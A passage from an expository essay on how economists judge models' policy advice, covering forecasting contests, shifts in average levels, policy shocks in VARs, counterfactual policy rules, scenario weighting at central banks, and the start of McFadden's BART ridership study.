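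In his comment on Christ's paper, Friedman answered that a naive model can evaluate policies too, because one can assert that a policy will have no effect. If "no change" predicts the next year as well as the econometric model does, he asked, might it not predict the effect of a policy change equally well? The econometric model's estimates of policy effects came from year-to-year changes in the data, which the model had failed to predict. Friedman accepted that a model might fail on one kind of change and succeed on another, but he called believing this without evidence "a pure act of faith". He thought failure on one kind should reduce our confidence about related kinds.

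Friedman was right to place the burden of proof on Klein and Christ. They had estimated their equations from little more than 20 annual observations, and Christ offered no separate evidence about the effects of policy. But the naive model's good score doesn't show that policy has no effect.

Suppose that each billion dollars of tax cuts raises consumer spending by $0.8 billion, and that other influences, which nobody can predict, typically move spending by $10 billion a year. If taxes usually change by about $1 billion, an economist who knows the exact effect of tax cuts will have a typical forecast error of $10 billion, and one who assumes they have no effect will have a typical error of $10.03 billion. Decades of forecasts would not show which of them was right. Yet a tax cut of $20 billion would raise spending by $16 billion, and only the first economist would have predicted that increase.

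The economist in this example must have learned the effect of tax cuts from something other than the forecasting record, such as surveys of how individual households responded. Christ recommended using more data of this kind. He also wanted to include the war years, which he had left out, because the outside influences on the economy changed much more in wartime than in peacetime.

### Later forecasting contests

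Economists kept testing large models against simple rules. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) compared a large model developed at the Federal Reserve and two universities with Box–Jenkins models, which forecast each variable from its own past values. *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972) compared the quarterly models then available. Simple models did well enough in comparisons like these to become very popular among academics in the 1970s.

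DSGE models seemed to do better. In the 2000s, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters showed that a fairly large DSGE model could forecast as well as purely statistical models, and central banks began to take such models seriously. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) note that economists had taken this success as evidence that the models were also suitable for studying policy counterfactuals.

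Edge and Gürkaynak tested the Smets–Wouters DSGE model on American data from 1992 onwards. They compared its forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff and those of a statistical model that uses the same seven data series but no economic theory. To make the comparison fair, they re-estimated both models for each of 104 staff forecasts, using only the figures available at the time. The Smets–Wouters model's errors were similar to those of the other two and often smaller.

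They then asked how good the best forecasts were. For each method, they fitted a line

actual value = a + b × forecast.

Good forecasts would give a = 0 and b = 1 and account for much of the variation in the actual values. The table shows the results for forecasts four quarters ahead, counting the current quarter as the first.

| | Inflation: slope b | Inflation: variation explained | GDP growth: slope b | GDP growth: variation explained |
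|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 0.21 | 2% | 0.51 | 8% |
| Statistical model | 0.21 | 4% | 0.08 | 1% |
| Federal Reserve staff | 0.21 | 2% | −0.12 | 0% |

All three methods forecast very badly. Using the period's average inflation and growth as the forecast every time would have been about as accurate, although a policymaker could not have known those averages in advance. The DSGE model's typical error in forecasting inflation six quarters ahead was 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, which implies a 95 percent range 3.6 points wide, too wide to help a central bank keep inflation near 2 percent.

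The DSGE model's good relative record was weak support for its policy advice, because it had only matched other forecasts that contained almost no information. This does not show that the model was useless for policy, since a model that is right about policy can forecast badly when the average level of a variable shifts or when policy succeeds.

### When the average shifts

In the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that when the average level of a variable suddenly changes, a rule with no causal content can forecast better than a model that represents the causes correctly.

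Suppose that inflation equals 6 minus the interest rate, and an economist's model has exactly this equation. With the interest rate at 4 percent, inflation is 2 percent. Then something outside the model, such as a lasting change in world trade, raises inflation by 3 points at every interest rate. In the third year after the change, the central bank raises the interest rate by 1 point. The last column of the table adds the model's estimate of the effect of the interest rate change to the no-change forecast.

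| Year | Interest rate | Actual inflation | Model's forecast | No-change forecast | No change plus model's policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The model's inflation forecast is wrong by 3 points every year, while the no-change rule is wrong by only 1 point on average. A central bank that chose between them by forecast accuracy would pick the no-change rule, which implies that raising the interest rate has no effect on inflation. But the model correctly predicts that a one-point rise lowers inflation by exactly one point.

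Hendry and Grayham Mizon argued in 2000 that economists should therefore not choose policy models by how well they forecast. A causal model may be right about the effects of policy and still forecast less accurately than a rule that has no implications for policy. Hendry and Mizon suggested combining the two, as in the last column of the table, where the forecast is wrong only in the first year. Adding a model's latest error to its next forecast, a practice that Lucas described, would give the same numbers here.

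This argument assumes that whatever shifted the average left the effect of policy unchanged. That is true in the example by assumption, but a banking crisis might both lower spending and change how spending responds to interest rates. If defenders of a model blame every failed forecast on such a shift, no forecast could count against the model. They should be able to say what caused the shift and why that cause would not have changed the effect of the policy.

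The reverse problem is harder to notice, because the forecasts stay good. Suppose the average doesn't shift and the interest rate stays between 3.75 and 4.25 percent, but a one-point rise in the rate comes to lower inflation by half a point instead of 1 point. If inflation is still 2 percent when the interest rate is 4 percent, the model's forecasts will be off by at most an eighth of a point. The central bank will discover the change only when it raises the interest rate by 2 points and gets half the fall in inflation it wanted.

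### When policy works

Successful policy can also hide its own effects. Suppose that the temperature of a room equals the temperature outside plus whatever the heating adds, and that a thermostat sets the heating to 20 minus the outside temperature:

room = outside + heating, and heating = 20 − outside.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives room = 20. The heating adds 20 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside and 8 when it is 12, so the room stays at 20. Someone who studied the records would find no relationship between heating and room temperature and could forecast the room temperature perfectly without looking at the heating. If they concluded that the heating was useless and turned it off on a freezing night, the room would fall to 0 degrees. Controlling for the outside temperature would not reveal the heating's effect, because in the records the outside temperature always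 falls by exactly as much as the heating rises.

Heating can look harmful when a weaker thermostat closes only part of the gap between the outside temperature and 20 degrees.

| Share of the gap closed | Room when it is 0 outside | Room when it is 10 outside | Apparent effect of one more degree of heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Four fifths | 16 | 18 | −0.25 |
| Half | 10 | 15 | −1 |

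The true effect of an extra degree of heating is one degree in every row. The heating adds the most warmth on the coldest days, and when it makes up only part of the shortfall from the target temperature, the room is also coldest on those days. The true effect would show up if the thermostat sometimes went wrong. For example, if it stuck and added one degree too many, the room would reach 21.

Edge and Gürkaynak explain that if a central bank raises interest rates whenever it expects inflation to rise, and the policy succeeds, only unforeseeable shocks will move inflation away from its target. The Federal Reserve's forecasting record fits this explanation. Christina Romer and David Romer found the staff's inflation forecasts excellent up to eight quarters ahead, but their data included years when inflation swung widely. From 1992 inflation stayed close to a constant level, which left little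 to forecast.

Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasts from such a period are not a good test of a model, which seems right. They also suggest, less convincingly, that the DSGE model's poor record can be evidence in its favour, because the model implies that strong monetary policy makes inflation hard to predict. As they point out, a model in which inflation is a constant plus random noise has the same implication, so the poor record gives no reason to prefer the DSGE model to that one. They also acknowledge that their version of the model allows some inflation to be predictable, and they did not work out how much.

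Successful policy explains why the forecasts captured so little of the variation in inflation, but not why the slope was so low. If a model is right, inflation should on average turn out as forecast, so the slope should be about 1 even if most of the variation is unpredictable. The DSGE model's slope for inflation was 0.21, about three standard errors below 1. When its forecast was a point higher than usual, inflation was typically only a fifth of a point higher. Errors in estimating the model's 36 parameters would cause some of this shortfall even if its equations were correct, so the low slope doesn't refute the model. But it is a stronger reason for doubt than the small share of variation explained.

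### Why success on new data still matters

The argument so far suggests that we can learn little about policy advice from forecasting records. But Northcott argues in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* that economists should care about these records more than they do. He distinguishes prediction, which means forecasting data that don't exist yet, from accommodation, which means fitting past data.

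If the dollar rose today, the reason may be higher expected interest rates, good news from manufacturers or political trouble abroad. All of these explanations fit the fact that it rose, so the fact gives no reason to prefer one of them. Far fewer theories would have correctly forecast the rise. Northcott expresses this with the ratio

p(E | H) / p(E | H*),

where p(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if hypothesis H is true, and H* is a rival hypothesis. If both hypotheses imply the evidence, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't help to choose between them. If the evidence had a probability of 80 percent under H and 20 percent under H*, the ratio is 4 and the evidence favours H.

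Christ's consumption equation shows the danger of relying on accommodation. Households spent far more in 1946 and 1947 than Klein's equation implied. They also held about twice as much money as at any time between the wars, so Christ added money holdings to the equation. The new equation fitted 1946 and 1947 well, but it predicted spending of $76.0 billion in 1948, when the actual figure was $82.8 billion. He then replaced money holdings with the previous year's spending, as Klein had advised, and the error fell by about half. He had already seen the 1948 figures, so the improved equation needed a test on later years. Christ also warned that economists who choose equations after looking at the data will be too confident in their estimates.

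Northcott accepts accommodation in four situations. The first is when an explanation has no plausible rival, as when economists explain the German hyperinflation of 1923 by the rapid growth of the money supply. The second is when economists already accept a theory and need the data only to fill in a number. The third is when they have further evidence about the particular case, such as a historian's discovery that local restaurants cut wages after a generous owner retired. The fourth is when the evidence comes from a controlled experiment, which rules out rival explanations by design.

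He also thinks that many economists rely on accommodation because they take only certain rival explanations seriously. Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer explained the link between money and income with a model of rational, optimising households. Friedman and Schwartz had already explained the same aggregate data, but they assumed that people confuse changes in money with changes in real value. Benhabib and Farmer do not mention this explanation in their paper. If one admits only models with rational households, the fit of their model looks like strong support because it has no competitor. Otherwise, the two explanations fit these data equally well.

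Northcott concludes that, outside the four exceptions, a model needs a record of successful prediction before policymakers should rely on it. This would exclude a lot of advice about whole economies. He cites Gregor Betz's finding that forecasts of GDP more than 18 months ahead do no better than assuming that growth will stay the same, and that they have not improved in 50 years. Northcott allows that detailed local knowledge might sometimes be enough. For example, a concert hall manager may know that cheaper tickets will bring in more people. But Northcott would trust this knowledge much more if the manager had forecast attendance correctly in the past.

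Northcott's demand protects well against models that fit the past only because they were adjusted until they did. But his ratio shows that new data are not enough for policy. As long as the toy firm keeps its advertising rule, S = 3D and S = 3A imply the same sales, so each new December gives a ratio of 1. New data help to choose between two accounts of a policy's effect only if the accounts imply different outcomes, which usually happens only when the policy has changed.

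Even new data may not be a hard test of a model. Edge and Gürkaynak point out that economists designed the Smets–Wouters model to explain the relatively calm years on which they then tested it. It had no banks or financial markets, and nothing in it stopped interest rates from falling far below zero. In the 2008 crisis, its forecasts missed the recession and then its severity, and implied deeply negative interest rates. Professional forecasters missed the recession too, but adjusted faster once it had begun. Edge and Gürkaynak expected economists to add the missing parts to the next models, and thought the real test of those models would be the first business cycle after they were built.

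### Which forecast failures should lower trust

The most damaging forecast errors are those that change with policy. In the inflation example, the model's forecast was 3 points too low both before and after the central bank raised the interest rate. This constant error suggests that the model is wrong about average inflation but right about the effect of the interest rate. If the higher rate had lowered inflation by only half a point, actual inflation would have been 4.5 percent, and the error would have grown from 3 points to 3.5.

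An economist can look for this pattern by checking whether a model's errors change when policy changes. But the check works only if policy changed for reasons unrelated to other influences on inflation. If the central bank raised the interest rate because it expected inflation to rise for a reason the model left out, the error would grow even if the model's estimate of the interest rate's effect were exactly right.

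A failed forecast is also stronger evidence against a model when the forecaster had less to guess. Christ gave his model the true 1948 values of the variables it took from outside, such as government spending, so wrong guesses about them could not explain its errors. Friedman defended this as the correct procedure, because the model was meant only to predict what would happen if those variables took certain values.

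Another bad sign is when a little new data greatly changes the estimates behind the policy advice. Adding two years of data to the wage equation reversed the estimated effect of private income on wages. A minister asking how a public works programme would affect wages could have got opposite answers from the 1941 and 1947 versions of the equation. This is a reason to distrust the advice even if both versions had forecast total wages well.

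Other forecasting failures should reduce trust in some uses of a model but not in others. After 2008, central banks had good reason not to use a model that left out banks to plan for a financial crisis, or one that left out the lower limit on interest rates to decide what to do when rates were close to zero. The same failures give less reason to doubt either model's estimate of what a quarter-point rate rise does in normal times, since that estimate may rest on other evidence.

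## Conditional forecasts, scenarios and policy counterfactuals

A central bank can't forecast inflation without assuming something about its own interest rate, because the rate affects inflation. Central banks handle this in several ways that are easy to confuse. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if the interest rate follows a given path, such as the one financial markets expect. A scenario is a description of how the economy would develop if some other assumption changed, such as the price of oil, and it usually includes an explanation of the mechanism. A counterfactual under another policy rule is an estimate of what would happen if the bank responded differently to economic conditions.

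Projections from December 2007 show how conditional forecasts, scenarios and policy counterfactuals can get mixed up. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios that the Federal Reserve's staff prepared that month for its policy committee. In six, the interest rate followed an estimated policy rule, and in the seventh it followed the path implied by futures prices. Projected growth for 2008 was 1.3 percent in the baseline (the staff's central projection), −0.4 percent in a credit crunch and 1.6 percent on the futures path.

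The credit crunch figure includes the policy response that the rule would produce, so it doesn't show what would happen if the committee did nothing. The 1.6 percent is also easy to misread. If traders expected lower rates because they thought the economy would weaken, their expectations were a reason to forecast weaker growth, even though setting rates at the levels they expected would have raised growth.

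*2025 EU wide stress test Scenario macrofinanziario* (2025), the scenario document for European regulators' 2025 bank stress test, assumes that governments and central banks take no action beyond what the baseline contains. It warns that the interest rates it reports "do not provide any information on potential policy decisions".

### What a rate of 4 percent can mean

An invented economy that lasts two years shows how much the reason for an interest rate matters. The normal interest rate is 3 percent, and inflation is 2 percent when demand is normal. Let r be the number of points by which the rate exceeds 3 percent, p the number by which inflation exceeds 2 percent, and d the upward push from strong demand. A higher rate lowers inflation in the same year. A higher rate expected next year also lowers inflation this year, because people cut back their spending in advance:

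p₁ = d₁ − 0.5r₁ − 0.5 × (expected r₂) and p₂ = d₂ − 0.5r₂.

Under its existing rule, the central bank raises the rate by 1 point for each point of inflation above 2 percent, so r = p. In every row of the table, the rate is 4 percent in both years.

| Why the rate is 4 percent | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule, strong demand (d = 2, then 1.5) | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Stricter rule r = 2p, less strong demand (d = 1.5, then 1) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
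| Normal demand, bank surprises people each year | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Normal demand, bank announces both years' rates at the start | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Someone who sees a rate of 4 percent under the existing rule should forecast inflation of 3 percent. An official who imposes 4 percent when demand is normal should expect 1.5 percent or less. The forecasts differ because a 4 percent rate under the rule is a sign of strong demand, as advertising was for the toy firm, while the imposed rate is not. The last two rows show that the effects of an imposed path also depend on whether people know about it in advance.

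A forecast "conditional on a rate of 4 percent" is therefore incomplete until the forecaster explains why the rate is 4 percent. A purely statistical forecast averages over the usual reasons for past rate changes. If most past rate rises were responses to demand, the forecast will be close to the first row. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, credit Juan Antolín-Díaz and colleagues with a general method that lets the forecaster choose which kinds of shock produce the rate path.

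### Vector autoregressions and policy surprises

To fill in the last two rows for a real economy, economists need evidence of what happens when the rate changes for reasons unrelated to demand. A method for finding it grew out of work by Christopher Sims. In 1980 Sims objected that the large models in the Cowles tradition relied on "incredible" restrictions, meaning that their builders left variables out of equations without good reason to think they belonged out. He proposed starting with a vector autoregression (VAR), a small system in which each variable depends on recent values of all the variables. With one lag, the equations for the interest rate i and inflation π are

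iₜ = a₁ + b₁iₜ₋₁ + c₁πₜ₋₁ + uₜ and πₜ = a₂ + b₂iₜ₋₁ + c₂πₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Economists can estimate these equations by ordinary regression and use them to forecast without any theory of behaviour. The errors u and e are the parts of the rate and of inflation that past data did not predict. A policy counterfactual requires more, because u combines the bank's normal response to news about the economy with a policy shock, which is a departure from the bank's normal behaviour.

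The data alone can't separate the two. Suppose that u and e each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Perhaps all of u is policy shocks, all of e is demand shocks, and policy has no immediate effect on inflation. But with m for the policy shock and n for the demand shock, each with a variance of 1 and independent of the other, the truth might also be

u = 0.8m + 0.6n and e = −0.6m + 0.8n.

Both variances are again 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Here a policy shock that raises the rate by 1 point immediately lowers inflation by 0.75 points. Demand moves the rate and inflation in the same direction and policy moves them in opposite directions, so their contributions to the covariance cancel. The VAR forecasts equally well in either case.

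An economist can choose between the two accounts by adding an assumption. If prices take longer than one period to respond to the interest rate, the first account is right. A weaker assumption is that policy shocks that raise the rate never raise inflation, and that demand shocks never move inflation and the rate in opposite directions. It allows the immediate effect of a rate increase on inflation to be zero or a fall of any size, so it identifies only a set of possible values.

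Economists can better isolate the effects of policy by using information from outside the model. Christina Romer and David Romer built a widely used record of Federal Reserve policy changes that the Fed's own forecasts did not explain. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson measured how far market interest rates jump around central bank announcements.

Economists can use identified policy shocks to build a counterfactual path. Suppose that when a central bank unexpectedly raises its interest rate by 1 point, the rate is still half a point higher in the next quarter, and inflation is 0.2 points lower after one quarter and 0.4 points lower after two. To estimate the effect of keeping the rate 1 point higher for two quarters, economists start with a surprise of 1 point. This leaves the rate only half a point higher in the second quarter, so they add a second surprise of half a point. Inflation is then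 0.2 points lower in the second quarter and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 points lower in the third.

This calculation assumes that the surprise caused the rate to stay high, but the surprise may only have signaled later changes that were coming anyway. *Control VAR* (2025) splits the later path of policy that a surprise predicts into a part that the surprise causes and a part that would have happened regardless. If the second part isn't zero, the usual estimate attributes effects of the later changes to the surprise. In the example, if 0.2 of the half point in the second quarter was coming anyway, the economist would need a second surprise of 0.7 points, and the estimated effects of the first one would be wrong too.

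### Modest interventions

These calculations assume that people keep expecting the central bank to follow its old policy rule, even though it surprises them every quarter. Lucas's critique applies directly, since people who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction will change what they expect. In 2003 Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued that the method is still sound for modest interventions, which are too small and too brief to make people doubt that the old rule is in force. Central banks often depart from their usual behaviour, and people have learned to ignore small departures.

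Leeper and Zha also proposed checking whether an intervention is modest by comparing its effect with the range of effects that ordinary policy surprises would have over the same period. Suppose that surprises are independent, have a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, and affect the economy in proportion to their total. The total over two quarters then has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2 = 0.35 points. Two quarter-point rises in a row add up to 0.5 points, or 1.4 standard deviations, so people need not think that policy has changed. Eight in a row add up to 2 points. The standard deviation over eight quarters is 0.25 × √8 = 0.71 points, so this is 2.8 standard deviations, and people would be right to suspect a new rule.

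The check measures how unusual the surprises look, which is only a rough guide to what people believe. For example, a single quarter-point cut could change expectations at once if the governor announced the same day that the bank no longer cared about inflation. The argument also covers few of the changes that officials debate most, such as responding much more strongly to inflation for years to come.

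### Reproducing a change of rule with announcements

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 how economists can use evidence on policy shocks to study a lasting change in the policy rule. Their main assumption is that policy affects people only through the current and expected path of the interest rate. If so, people respond the same way whether a given expected path comes from a new rule or from the old rule plus announced departures from it.

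The invented economy satisfies this assumption because its two equations for inflation contain current and expected interest rates but not the rule. Suppose demand is strong, with d = 2 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. Under the existing rule r = p, the interest rate is 4 percent and inflation is 3 percent in both years. The bank wants to know what would happen under the stricter rule r = 2p.

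An economist starts by estimating the effects of two kinds of policy shock under the existing rule. One is a surprise in this year's rate, and the other is a news shock, an announcement this year that next year's rate will be higher than the rule implies. The first three rows of the table show the results as deviations from normal. An announced rise of 1 point raises next year's rate by only two thirds of a point, because the announcement also lowers inflation and the rule lowers the rate in response. The announcement lowers this year's rate for the same reason.

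| | Rate, year 1 | Inflation, year 1 | Rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand under the existing rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surprise of 1 point this year | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| News of 1 point for next year | −2/9 | −2/9 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Demand + 0.625 × surprise + 0.75 × news | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The economist then looks for a surprise of size s and news of size n that together make the rate obey the stricter rule in both years. For the second year, this requires

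1 + (2/3)n = 2 × (1 − (1/3)n),

which gives n = 0.75. The same condition for the first year is

1 + (2/3)s − (2/9)n = 2 × (1 − (1/3)s − (2/9)n),

which gives s = 0.625. The last row adds everything up. Under the stricter rule, the rate would be 4.25 percent and then 4.5 percent, and inflation would be about 2.63 percent and then 2.75 percent. Solving the model directly with r = 2p gives exactly the same numbers, but the economist did not need the model's equations or any estimate of how much expectations matter. The estimated responses were enough.

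If the economist had instead used a surprise in each year, the calculation would have given inflation of 2.75 percent in the first year. That is too high, because people in this version don't expect the second year's higher rate and so don't cut their spending in advance.

In practice, an interest rate path covers many future quarters, and an exact answer may require a separate news shock for each. Economists have identified only a few such shocks, so they look for the combination that comes closest to the new rule. Kitagawa and Martinalli show that economists choosing an announced path needn't separate the policy shocks from one another, which makes this easier. In the example, two shocks that each mix surprise with news would work as well, as long as the mixtures differ.

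The method also requires effects to be proportional and additive, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect whatever else is happening. People must believe the new rule as readily as they believed past announcements. Some policy changes fall outside these limits. The effects of policy can depend on how erratic it is as well as on the path people expect, as in Lucas's account of the Phillips curve. A much higher inflation target would lead firms to change their prices more often, so effects would no longer be proportional. Past shocks to the interest rate give no direct evidence about an instrument that nobody has used before.

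McKay and Wolf's result is a substantial answer to the Lucas critique, because it allows for changes in expectations without a full model of tastes and technology. But their main assumption is about what would happen under other policy rules, so economists can't test it with responses estimated under a single rule. They have to defend it with theory or with evidence from earlier changes of policy regime.

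### Does the choice of model matter?

Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, a paper first circulated in 2024, shows that economists can calculate some counterfactuals without estimating a VAR at all. A local projection is a separate regression for each horizon, for example of output a year from now on a shock today. Wang adds the interest rate over the period in which the bank would hold it fixed:

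yₜ₊ₕ = βxₜ + γ₀iₜ + γ₁iₜ₊₁ + … + γ_q iₜ₊q + error.

Here y is output or inflation h months ahead and x is, for example, a shock to the oil supply. β measures the effect of the oil shock when the central bank does not respond to it for the next q months. Because the bank sets the interest rate in response to the same events that move output, Wang uses only the rate changes caused by identified policy shocks.

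Wang also proves that if a VAR and a structural model with forward-looking households and firms imply the same responses to shocks, they give the same counterfactual for a given interest rate path. The proof assumes that effects are additive and that policy works only through the expected path of the rate. Economists who disagree about how the economy works can therefore agree about the effects of such a policy, which is another instance of Marschak's maxim. They may still disagree about a policy outside those assumptions, such as a higher inflation target.

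Wang applies the method to American policy after the pandemic, asking what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had begun to tighten in November 2021 instead of February 2022. Starting earlier and continuing for longer would have reduced inflation more, but output would have fallen further and for longer. Wang acknowledges that a series of surprises is most credible for short periods and moderate changes, and least credible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction. Assuming that the Fed announces the whole path at the start avoids this problem but usually requires more kinds of identified policy shock.

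### From an estimate to a decision

A policymaker who has an estimated effect must still decide how much to rely on it. Kitagawa and Martinalli compare two rules for choosing an interest rate path. Under the plug-in rule, the policymaker treats the best estimate as exact, while under the Bayes rule they choose the path with the lowest average loss across the plausible values of the effect.

William Brainard's work of the 1960s on a simpler version of the problem shows why the two differ. Suppose inflation is 1 point too high, and economists estimate that each point on the interest rate lowers it by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.25. The plug-in rule raises the rate by 1/0.5 = 2 points. The rise that minimises the expected squared miss is

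0.5 / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 1.6 points.

The smaller rise leaves inflation 0.2 points too high on average, but it makes the outcome depend less on an uncertain effect. The expected squared miss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the plug-in rule.

In simulations based on estimates for the United States, the Bayes rule had a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule for 95.1 to 99.9 percent of the parameter values that Kitagawa and Martinalli tried. They also measured each rule's regret, which is the extra loss from using the rule without knowing the true effects. The plug-in rule's typical regret was almost 8 times that of the Bayes rule when the bank used surprises, and 3 times when it used announcements.

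They then asked what path the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, should have taken over the eight quarters from the start of 2006, given the data available at the time. With surprises, both rules recommended much tighter policy than the actual one, though the Bayes path was smoother and more moderate. With announcements, the Bayes rule recommended moderate tightening followed by easing, while the plug-in recommendation changed shape and even sign.

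The same data can support opposite advice, depending on how the bank delivers the path and how the adviser handles uncertainty. Kitagawa and Martinalli say their first method requires such large surprises for several quarters in a row that it is hard to believe people would keep being surprised. Their second method uses only three identified shocks, so the announcement fixes the expected path at only some horizons. Neither calculation accounts for the new evidence about how policy works that would come from acting on the advice.

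### Central bank practice since 2024

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, published a review of forecasting at the Bank of England. Since 1996 the Bank had presented its forecasts as fan charts, which use shaded bands to show a range of possible outcomes. According to Adrian and colleagues, Bernanke found the charts hard to interpret and recommended relying more on scenarios with an explicit economic story. He also recommended replacing or thoroughly revising COMPASS, the Bank's main DSGE model, partly because of weaknesses in how it represented the effects of monetary policy.

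The Bank released an updated DSGE model in 2025 and began publishing scenarios regularly that November. In April 2026, with energy supplies from the Middle East in doubt, it replaced its central forecast with three scenarios. It still publishes fan charts in its online data, but now bases them only on past forecast errors. Scenarios have become more common at other central banks too. Adrian and colleagues cite a survey of 25 central banks in which the share using them rose from about 25 percent before the pandemic to about 45 percent in 2025.

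A scenario is most useful for judging policy when it comes with an interest rate path. The Swedish central bank, the Riksbank, has published scenarios regularly since 2023 and gives a path for each one, so readers can see how it would respond to different events. But these scenarios all apply the same policy rule to different conditions. To judge whether the rule is good, readers would need to see the same conditions under a different rule.

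Scenarios also come without probabilities. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, introduced a method for weighting them, which the 2026 paper, published in the Federal Reserve's discussion series, applies to the Fed's own scenarios. Each scenario j gets a distribution of possible outcomes pⱼ(y), and the method chooses weights αⱼ so that the mixture

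f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + α_J p_J(y)

comes as close as possible to a reference distribution, such as one from a survey of forecasters.

For December 2007, the scenario weights depend heavily on which forecast is the reference. By the paper's conversion, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw a 25 percent chance that output would fall over 2008, while professional forecasters on average saw a 7 percent chance. The credit crunch scenario gets a weight of 24 percent when the New York staff's forecast is the reference and 1 percent when the professional forecasters' is. Even the best mixture of scenarios fitted the New York distribution poorly, because the scenarios were not severe enough. The method seems useful here, since the poor fit could have warned the staff that they needed a more severe scenario.

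Adrian and colleagues caution that the weights can be read as probabilities only if all the scenarios and the reference come from one model and the scenarios' assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. Under the method, no scenario can have more weight than the baseline. When the New York reference was used, the baseline, the credit crunch and two optimistic scenarios all had the same weight, 23.8 percent, which suggests that this limit helped to set the weights.

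The committee can't choose a policy from the weights alone either, because each scenario assumes a particular policy response. A high weight on a credit crunch in which the Fed follows its usual rule is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how much an extra rate cut would help. The authors describe the method as a tool for assessing risk, not a decision rule, and point out that cutting rates in response to a risk may reduce the risk. Staff at the Bank of England have tried the method on the three scenarios of April 2026. The ECB (European Central Bank) presented it to a wider audience in a November blog post, *Looking beyond the baseline* (Zimic, 2026).

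The ECB has been changing both its scenarios and the models behind them. Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring an uncertain future with the help of scenarios*, explain that the ECB's central forecast is reliable when inflation and growth are stable, but that recent crises might have changed the structure of the economy. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026), in *Still fit for purpose?*, describe rerunning the ECB models' forecasts for the inflation surge after the pandemic with actual energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates instead of the original assumptions, much as Christ had given his model the true values for 1948. The models still underestimated inflation, so wrong assumptions about these variables did not fully explain the errors.

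They blame the way the models link energy prices to other prices. The ECB had estimated a linear link, mostly from years of low inflation. In the linear model, a 10 percent rise in energy and food prices raises other consumer prices by 0.09 percent. In a newer model, the effect ranges from 0.12 to 0.22 percent depending on the state of the economy, and it is stronger when the shock is large and inflation is already high. The rerun can't prove this explanation, because shortages of parts and materials also raised prices, and the ECB's large models usually leave out those shortages.

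The ECB applied this lesson in March 2026, when war in the Middle East threatened oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Instead of just scaling up the baseline, its staff assumed that energy prices had a stronger effect in the more severe scenarios. investingLive (2026) reported that inflation for the year was 2.6 percent in the baseline. In the adverse scenario, the war stopped 40 percent of the shipments, oil reached $119 a barrel, and inflation was 3.5 percent. The ECB published new scenarios with its June projections, and its *Proiezioni macroeconomiche BCE* stated that they "are not forecasts" and that staff gave them no probabilities.

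The slides for the ECB's *Central banking models in times of uncertainty* (2026) describe a set of models for different purposes, with "no aspiration to build a model that includes everything". One recent addition, from Schröder's *Multivariate uncertainty and distributional transmission* (2026), lets the effect of a shock depend on the conditions when it occurs. Schröder applied the geopolitical shock of January 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, to the economy of December 2025. The shock raised the risk of stagnation combined with high inflation by less than it had in 2022.

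If the effects of shocks depend on economic conditions, economists can't simply add up average past responses, as calculations with policy shocks do. The ECB's evidence that firms change prices more often when inflation is high suggests that a rate rise at such times would reduce inflation more, and output less, than estimates from low-inflation years imply.

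## Testing predicted policy effects against experiments

Economists can test a model's predictions about policy by comparing them with the results of an intervention that they did not use to fit the model. This test removes part of the dispute, because economists would judge models by their predictions, as Friedman wanted, and those predictions would be about the effects of new policies, as the Cowles economists wanted.

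Predicted policy effects are hard to test because the true effects are hard to find. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, explains that an analyst predicting outcomes can set aside some of the data and check the model's predictions against it. An analyst estimating the effect of a training programme usually can't do this, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the training. A randomised experiment comes close to solving this problem. If chance decides who gets the training, the average difference in earnings between the two groups is the effect of the programme plus some sampling error.

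Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, separates three questions about a policy's effects. For a programme that pays families to keep their children in school, the questions are what the payments did in the villages that received them, what the same payments would do in another country or ten years later, and what an untried scheme would do, such as one that pays only for the last years of school. An experiment in the villages answers the first question. Heckman argues that its estimates don't carry over to other places or other policies without further assumptions. In lecture slides from 2022, also titled *Econometric Causality*, he adds that programme evaluation can deal with untried policies only by trying them in demonstration programmes.

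### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new electric railway about to open in the San Francisco area. Transport planners at the time relied on gravity models, which predict the number of trips between two zones from the size of the zones and the travel time between them. McFadden thought these models were too coarse to predict the effects of a new kind of transport, so he modelled the choices of individual commuters. As he recalls in Access Magazine, his team surveyed people before BART was running and interviewed them again in 1975.

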